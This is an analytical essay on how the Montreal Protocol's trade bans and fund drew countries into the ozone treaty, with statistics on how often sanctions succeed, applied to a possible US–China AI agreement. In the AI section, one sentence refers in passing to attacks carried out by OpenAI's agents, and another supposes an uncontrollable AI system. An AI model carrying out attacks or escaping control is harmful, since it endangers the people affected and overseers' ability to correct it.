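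Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories, could drift upwards and destroy this ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so no country could make much progress alone, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) points out. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and use of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.

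### What the trade rules banned

The trade rules are in Article 4 of the treaty. The 1987 wording, in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), set out a series of bans that would widen over several years:

| Trade with non-members | The 1987 plan | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals | ban within a year of the treaty taking effect | banned it from January 1990 |
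| Selling the chemicals | ban from 1993, for developing-country members only | extended the ban to all members |
| Buying products that contain them | list the products within three years, then ban them within a year | listed six groups, including refrigerators and car air conditioners, from May 1992 |
| Buying products made with them | decide within five years whether a ban was feasible | decided in 1993 that it was not |

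Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies for such exports.

The last ban in the table would have been the widest, because manufacturers used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. But a circuit board cleaned with CFCs carries no trace of them, and testing other goods for tiny residues would have cost far more than it was worth. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the members concluded that a ban was "not feasible".

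A non-member could escape the bans without joining the treaty if it kept within the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it. Members also closed a gap when they added more chemicals to the treaty. Under UNEP's amended *Article 4*, a country that rejects the limits on a new chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical.

### Barrett's tipping point

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett explained why the ban was a believable threat. Governments often hesitate to carry out a severe trade penalty because it also hurts their own traders, but members had a reason to want this one. If only members cut back, CFC factories can move to countries outside the treaty and export to members, which economists call leakage. Members would lose business and the ozone layer would gain little. The ban kept the products of relocated factories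 out of members' markets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found very few examples of factories moving to escape the treaty in its *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

The ban also makes the value of joining depend on how many others have joined. Barrett modelled this in 2016, and lecture slides in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) give his formulas. A country that joins can no longer trade in these goods with countries outside, and one that stays out can no longer trade in them with members. Every country benefits from other countries' cuts whether it joins or not, so those benefits drop out of the comparison:

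loss from joining = cost of cutting − own benefit from cutting + *g* × other countries outside

loss from staying out = *g* × other countries inside

Here *g* is the value of trade with one other country. Suppose there are eleven identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, protection worth 3. If all eleven make the cuts, each gains 33 − 10 = 23. But without a trade ban, each country saves 10 − 3 = 7 by leaving the cuts to others, so none joins.

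Now add a ban, with *g* equal to 2:

| Other countries already inside | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | The country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0 | stays out |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | stays out |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | stays out |
| 7 | 13 | 14 | joins |
| 10 | 7 | 20 | joins |

Seven members is the tipping point, after which each remaining country does better by joining, and the advantage grows with every new member. A treaty that starts with too few members falls apart because they do better by leaving. With six members, for example, each would lose 17 by staying in and 10 by leaving. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that linking trade to such a problem produces, at best, a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what the others do.

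The ozone treaty started large because it could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven governments that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. Countries differ in size, so the members' share of world trade matters more than their number. By June 1990, the treaty's 60 members produced and used over 90% of the chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside, most of them newly formed or at war.

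South Korea is the best example of a country that the ban helped to bring in. It made 36% of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected giving them up to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, before members had to stop selling it CFCs. The biggest threat to its exporters was a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which included most electronics. Members dropped that measure as unworkable a year after Korea joined.

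### Why China and India held out

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. This grace period and the trade ban did not persuade China and India to join. They had done little to damage the ozone layer, and hundreds of millions of their people would soon be able to afford refrigerators. In 1989 both governments warned that they would not sign unless developed countries paid much of the cost.

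The United States was the main obstacle to paying developing countries. In May 1990 it opposed any new money, arguing that the World Bank already had enough. American allies, including British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, objected, and the White House reversed its position in mid-June, just before negotiators met in London. The Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990) reported that China estimated its costs at about $40 million over three years, close to UNEP's figure.

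The London meeting agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000. It also created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million for when China and India joined. Under UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. If members could not agree by consensus on how to run the fund, decisions needed a two-thirds majority that included most of the developing countries and most of the others, so neither group could outvote the other.

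Developing countries also gained protection in case the money did not arrive. The amended treaty said that their ability to comply would "depend upon" receiving finance and technology. A government that could not meet its limits because it had not received enough help could notify the other members, who would not start proceedings against it before considering its case. Iran had no comparable protection when the United States withdrew from their nuclear deal in 2018. The deal allowed Iran to stop complying in response, but Iran had already shipped its uranium abroad.

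Technology was harder to settle than money. Developing countries wanted the replacement chemicals on non-commercial terms, while Western manufacturers were investing millions in them. Negotiators compromised on "fair and most favourable conditions". India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, then said she would urge her government to join, a day after China had made a similar announcement (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990). China confirmed at a meeting in June 1991 that it would join, and the meeting also raised the fund to $200 million, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). The increase matched China's estimate of its costs. India joined in 1992.

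### Was it the ban or the payment?

The timing suggests that payment better explains why China and India joined. They had faced a possible trade ban since 1987 without joining, but both agreed to recommend joining within about two weeks of the American change of mind. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology.

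The OECD study gives the ban a larger role. It argues that the fund brought in China and India, and that the ban then made joining worthwhile for practically every other country. UNEP's list of members at the London meeting has more than twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and Thailand, although the study says that very few apart from Mexico had joined before then. Some may have joined because they expected a fund. Even so, the ban and the grace period seem to have been enough for many smaller countries, but not for China or India.

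The $80 million for China and India came to about four cents for each of their people. Either complying was cheap, or the promise to cover future costs mattered more than the opening sum. Indians expected much more. *The phase continues*, an article from the fund's early years in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, put the expected total for India at about $2 billion, of which it had received just over $10 million. India stayed in the treaty anyway. By then, leaving would have cut off its trade in these goods with nearly every other country, so the ban may have helped keep India in after the fund had attracted it.

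Payment and the ban also work better together in the example of eleven countries. If a fund pays a country's full cost of 10, the tipping point for that country falls from seven members to five. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett argued that the payments ensured developing countries were no worse off for joining, while the ban made every country worse off if it stayed out.

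Neither would have achieved much if CFCs had been hard to replace. In 1987 American industries insisted that they had no affordable alternatives. But the manufacturer DuPont had already announced that substitutes could be on sale within five years, given the right incentives, and many substitutes proved cheaper than expected. The electronics company Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by changing its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. Rabe (2026) notes that some large American firms were already patenting new chemicals and saw a commercial advantage in the treaty's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies.

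Scientific agreement also helped, though it was incomplete when the treaty was signed. An international assessment in 1988 and 1989 confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone losses. Members, who had already agreed to halve CFCs, then agreed to eliminate them. They could do this quickly because the treaty let them tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new round of ratifications. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the expected benefits exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough to justify some influential countries acting alone.

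Cheap substitutes and a shared danger probably made the treaty possible, and the fund brought in China and India. The trade ban best explains why an exporter like South Korea joined and why so few factories moved. According to the OECD study, nobody can measure these effects separately because they operated at the same time.

Joining also required little of China and India at first. The treaty's binding limits did not require them to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999 or end it until 2010. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's almost tripled, while American use, as the treaty measures it, fell to zero.

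### A rule without a named enemy

The trade ban in Article 4 does not name any country. It would have applied to the United States or France if either had stayed out, and it stopped applying to a country on the day that country joined. The American chip embargo, by contrast, names China, and the United States has not stated any safety commitment that would end it. A government that joins under a general rule can also say that it is accepting the same terms as everyone else, so joining looks less like surrendering to a rival.

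Barrett thought members could legitimately use the ban because every party had a voice in negotiating it. That was not entirely true of the 1987 treaty, since developing countries took little part in the early talks. In London, India's representative said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries. India considered the treaty unfair despite its neutral wording, and members persuaded India to join by changing the terms.

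Barrett contrasted the protocol's trade ban with a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009 but the Senate never did. The bill would have required officials to report every year on whether China and India had adopted standards at least as strict as America's, and it would have allowed charges on imports from countries without similar policies. He warned that if one country alone decided on penalties, they would lack legitimacy and could easily start a trade war.

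A general rule is also easier to defend under trade law. The World Trade Organization normally forbids import bans and requires its members to treat one another alike, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting health. Countries could have brought complaints against the ozone ban, but by 1997 none had. The treaty had more members than the WTO, and any country hurt by the ban could escape it by meeting the limits.

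### Would a similar ban work for AI?

To get a great power to join an AI treaty, a trade ban would have to harm it more than restraint would. China has a huge home market to fall back on. The United States already denies it the best chips, so a treaty could not threaten to take them away, and members would have to offer them as a benefit of joining. Members could still threaten to stop buying Chinese AI services, but customs controls cannot stop people from copying China's open-weight models.

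Inspectors could not tell from a car or a medicine whether an AI system had helped to design it, just as they could not tell from a circuit board whether it had been cleaned with CFCs. Members that wanted to refuse goods made with AI would have to block whole industries, at great cost to themselves, or trust exporters' accounts of how they made the goods. A ban would be easier to enforce on chips, chipmaking machines and access to data centres.

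The greater difficulty is that a rival would have to give up more than countries gave up under the Montreal Protocol. CFCs gave no government power over another, and industry could replace them. A country that gives up the most advanced AI may lose military and economic strength and may have no substitute. Suppose one of the eleven countries loses 30 from restraint instead of 10. Even if all ten others have joined, that country loses 27 overall by joining and 20 by staying out, so no coalition is large enough to persuade it to join.

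That result would change if the rival feared its own AI. In the example, a country that valued its own restraint at 15 instead of 3 would lose only 15 by joining the other ten, so it would join. Governments in 1987 had clear evidence that ozone loss would harm their own people. But even after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, neither Washington nor Beijing has treated the danger of AI as a reason to restrain its own companies.

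Money could not be the incentive it was in London. At 2025 prices, the $40 million that China asked for would buy about 1,300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, too few to train a leading model. China would more likely want chips, or equal limits on American companies. Negotiators could still protect China against broken promises, as the London bargain did, by making its limits depend on the United States keeping its own.

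An AI safety agreement could not rely on the Montreal Protocol's methods of checking compliance. Members mostly reported their own figures, and by August 1997 only 113 of about 160 had submitted data for 1995. Russia missed its limits, and smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. The ozone layer could recover despite some cheating, because the damage depended on the total that all countries released. With AI, a single hidden project could give one country a decisive lead or produce a system that nobody could control.

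A trade ban would probably be most useful after the United States and China had reached a deal. They and their partners control most of the chips and the largest markets, so few smaller countries could manage outside the agreement, and AI companies would gain little by moving to one that did. A ban is much less likely to bring about the deal itself, since China was one of the two countries that the ozone ban did not persuade to join without an offer.

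## How often sanctions work, by the statistics

Both sides of the debate can cite examples. Iran accepted nuclear limits under sanctions in 2015, then broke them under harsher sanctions after 2018. So researchers have counted hundreds of cases. By most counts, sanctions achieve at least part of their aim between a quarter and a half of the time, though by the strictest count they almost never do. Nearly all of these sanctions targeted countries much weaker than China or the United States.

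### The standard count

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or changed their aim, so the analysis counts 204 attempts. Hufbauer and colleagues gave each attempt two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

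Two scores of 3 multiply to 9, so an attempt counts as a success if sanctions helped substantially to achieve part of the aim. If a country got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions contributed little (2), the total is 8 and the attempt counts as a failure. By this rule, 70 of the 204 attempts (34%) succeeded. The scores rely on historians' views of each case, and Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves a good deal of judgment.

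The average hides large differences. This table gives the success rate by what the sanctions were for and how the two countries had got on beforehand:

| Aim of the sanctions | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as freeing a prisoner | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| A new government or democracy | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 20% | 33% | 0% |
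| Weakening armed forces | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Another major change of policy | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All aims | 46% | 33% | 19% |

An incident channel for AI would be a modest request by this standard, and binding limits on the most advanced AI would be a major one. Sanctions do not have a good record of winning either kind of request between hostile countries. The 40% success rate for weakening a hostile country's armed forces is higher, but it includes the two world wars. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it.

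Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3% of its national income against 1.6% in failures. For the last group of aims in the table, the figures were 5.5% and 0.7%. For China, a 5.5% loss would be roughly a trillion dollars a year.

These comparisons each cover only one or two factors. When Hufbauer and colleagues tested many factors together, the cost to the target still mattered, and sanctions did better against democracies and when the aim was modest. Friendly relations also helped, though the evidence for this was weaker. But all the factors together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in results, so the outcome is hard to predict even in a case that fits the pattern.

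### Pape's recount

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back to the book's 1990 edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted a success only if it passed three tests. The target had to concede a significant part of the demand, the threat or the sanctions had to come first, and there had to be no better explanation for the concession. Only five cases passed, about 4% of the total. He rejected the other 35 for these reasons:

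- In 18, force decided the outcome. Hyderabad, for example, gave way to India in 1948 because Indian troops conquered it in four days.
- In eight, the target made no real concession. The United States and the Netherlands kept their policies on Israel despite the Arab oil embargo of 1973.
- Six were trade disputes. Pape left these out because a government in a trade dispute only has to work out which choice will make it richer.
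- Three were too unclear to judge.

Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The book credited economic pressure with making Greece back down in a border conflict in 1925, but he points out that the League of Nations had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a show of naval force.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied that the study tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, while Pape was testing whether they caused it. Pape (1998) defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Both can be right about the same case. For example, white rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions. Pape credits the guerrilla war, but sanctions may have made that war harder for the government to fight.

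Pape's count, which excludes successes that depended on force, is the better guide to a dispute between nuclear powers. Nobody can follow up sanctions on China or the United States with an invasion or a sponsored coup, so those successes are weak evidence of what sanctions could achieve there.

His definitions also leave out embargoes that only try to weaken a rival, because these come with no demand that the rival could meet. The American chip controls are closer to these embargoes than to the sanctions in his count. The political scientist David Baldwin suggested that scholars and policymakers disagree about sanctions partly because they are talking about different things. This seems true of the debate over the chip controls.

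### Threats that were never carried out

A government that fears sanctions may give in before any are imposed. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) therefore covers threats as well as imposed sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of all cases were trade disputes, which Pape would have excluded.

The success rate in these data ranges from 27% to 56%, depending on how success is counted, so people can use the same dataset to argue that sanctions usually fail or that they usually work. The lower figure counts as successes only cases in which the target gave in fully or partly, and treats unknown outcomes as failures. The higher figure also counts negotiated settlements as successes and excludes unknown outcomes.

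Under the broader definition there were 576 successes, and 262 of them came before any sanctions began. A study limited to sanctions that governments actually imposed would miss all 262. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 150 countries are considering a policy that a powerful state has said it will punish:

| How the country reacts | Number | In a study of imposed sanctions? | In a study that includes threats? |
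|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the idea before anyone threatens it | 50 | no | no |
| Gives in when threatened | 40 | no | yes |
| Doubts the threat, then gives in once sanctions begin | 20 | yes | yes |
| Never gives in | 40 | yes | yes |

Sanctions fall only on the 60 countries in the last two rows, and 20 of those give in, a success rate of 33%. A study that also counts threats finds 60 successes in 100 cases. Countries that dropped the idea at once don't appear in the data, because nothing happened for researchers to record. If researchers could count them too, they would find that pressure worked on 110 of 150 countries, or 73%.

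Social scientists call this a selection problem. The easy targets give in early, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on the hard ones. The gap is smaller in the real data than in the example, partly because governments also make threats and then drop them. By the broader definition, roughly 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat succeeded, compared with 37% of those in which sanctions began.

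Counting threats can also make pressure look more effective than it is, because some countries that gave in would have changed course anyway. Hufbauer and colleagues found that nine of the 11 bare threats in their study worked, but thought that most of these targets were already inclined to change.

This probably does little to strengthen the case for pressing China. The usual success rates understate the effect of pressure on countries in general, but the successes they miss involved countries that were easy to frighten, and a great power is unlikely to be one.

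### Nuclear sanctions and countries that depend on America

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, looked for these hidden successes in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s the United States began to threaten, by law, to sanction countries that sought nuclear weapons. Miller found that sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way. Their main effect was to deter new programmes in countries that relied on the United States for trade or protection. The countries that went ahead had less to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed mostly failed.

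The cases in Hufbauer and colleagues' book broadly fit this account. South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, gave up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s under mild American pressure, while India and Pakistan built bombs despite sanctions. Pape disputes the Taiwan case, however, and lists it among the countries that made no real concession.

A similar law on AI might discourage countries that rely on American chips and protection from starting dangerous projects. It would probably deter China much less, because China already has a large AI industry and does not rely on the United States for its defence.

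### Why adversaries concede less than allies

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner attributed the low success rate against hostile countries to their expectation of future conflict. A country that expects more conflicts with the state imposing sanctions worries that giving in will damage its reputation and weaken it in the next dispute. An ally expects fewer such conflicts, so it can treat the demand as a single issue and weigh it against the harm from the sanctions. Governments are also more willing to impose sanctions on adversaries, so they use them most often against the countries that concede least.

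In the earlier example, a rival facing a conditional penalty joined because joining was worth 5 to it and staying out was worth only 4. If giving in also means losing 2 in later disputes, joining is worth only 3 and the rival stays out.

Drezner's argument applies strongly to the United States and China, which both expect to compete for decades. It is also a reason to prefer an agreement that limits both countries. If American companies accepted the same restraints at the same time, China would have less cause to fear that joining had weakened it.

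### Great powers as targets

The Global Sanctions Data Base is the newest large collection of sanctions cases. Its fourth release, which Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues describe in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2025), covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. EXEL Magazine reported that the database's compilers had found a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) put the consensus among scholars at about 40 per cent. *The global sanctions data base*, the paper that introduced the database, found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

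None of these rates is a useful forecast for China or the United States. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the median ratio of the sanctioning economy to the target's was about 105 to 1, while America's economy is less than twice the size of China's. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions were about as likely to succeed when the ratio was 10 or less, but even a ratio of 10 is far more unequal than that between America and China. They also warned against expecting sanctions to work as well on a very large target that is strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

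The United States was the most frequent target in Morgan and colleagues' data, with 103 cases, and China was the target in about 45. But Morgan and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for either country, and so many of their cases are trade disputes that a combined rate would say little about security. The closest precedents are a handful of famous cases:

| Target | Pressure | Aim | Result |
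|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1948 | Western controls on technology | weaken its armed forces | slowed some weapons, did little to the economy |
| China, from 1949 | similar controls | weaken its armed forces | much the same |
| United States, 1973 | Arab oil embargo | change its policy on Israel | a success in the 1990 edition of the book, a failure according to Pape |
| Soviet Union, 1980 | American grain embargo | oppose the invasion of Afghanistan | Soviet troops stayed until 1989 |
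| China, 1989 | mild American sanctions | condemn the Tiananmen Square killings | no major change of policy |

Even these cases are not all fair tests of whether sanctions work. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, informed officials hardly expected the 1989 sanctions to change Chinese policy. The Western technology controls were meant to slow a rival down, not to get it to sign an agreement. Five cases, some of them poor tests, are too few to give a success rate, but they do suggest that great powers can bear a good deal of economic pressure without giving up a policy they care about.

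Recent research on sanctions against large economies measures trade more than political results. *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4*, which used trade figures up to 2023, found that sanctions on Russia reduced its trade with the countries imposing them by a relatively small amount on average. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's and more closely tied to the countries that would have to take part, so sanctions on China would be harder to organise.

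*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models what would happen if pairs of countries, including the United States and China, stopped trading with each other. In one version of the model, some other countries would gain from a break between the United States and China, which would give them a reason to stay out of any coalition against either side. According to the study, its measure of economic power cannot predict who would win a bargain, because that also depends on what each side wants and what it would have to concede.

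Among Morgan and colleagues' cases with known outcomes, 51% of sanctions by several countries succeeded, compared with 31% of those by one country. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such difference overall, but among attempts at a major policy change, the successful ones had more international support. A coalition against China would need support from countries that trade heavily with China.

China could also rescue smaller countries that a coalition tried to punish, as the West rescued Yugoslavia after Stalin cut off trade with it in 1948. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that Western aid exceeded Yugoslavia's losses by 2.5% of its national income a year.

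### What is known about offers

There is much less evidence on offers. These datasets cover threats and sanctions, so they cannot give a success rate for offers made on their own. Even among sanctions cases, Morgan and colleagues found evidence of an offer in only about 3%. They stress that an offer may have been made even where they found no evidence of one, and they warn against using their data to test how offers work in general.

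Hufbauer and colleagues recommend offers when the stakes are high for both countries. Sanctions make refusing worse for the target country, but in such disputes it also loses a lot by giving in. An offer can reduce that loss enough to make a deal possible. Their main example is the promise to lift sanctions on Libya. They would also keep the threat of penalties, so that an offer does not simply reward bad behaviour. They base this advice on particular cases because their statistical tests do not include offers.

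*Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid, argues that a country already giving aid is better placed to threaten sanctions because it has something to take away. But the target may give up the aid first. According to Pape, Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States in 1977 before Washington could use the aid to press it on human rights.

If Washington offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI, it would therefore have to choose between delivering them in stages and delivering them all at once. With staged deliveries, it could stop if China broke the agreement, but Beijing might refuse to depend on a supply that a rival could cut off. Beijing would find a single large delivery more attractive, but it would leave Washington with nothing to withhold.
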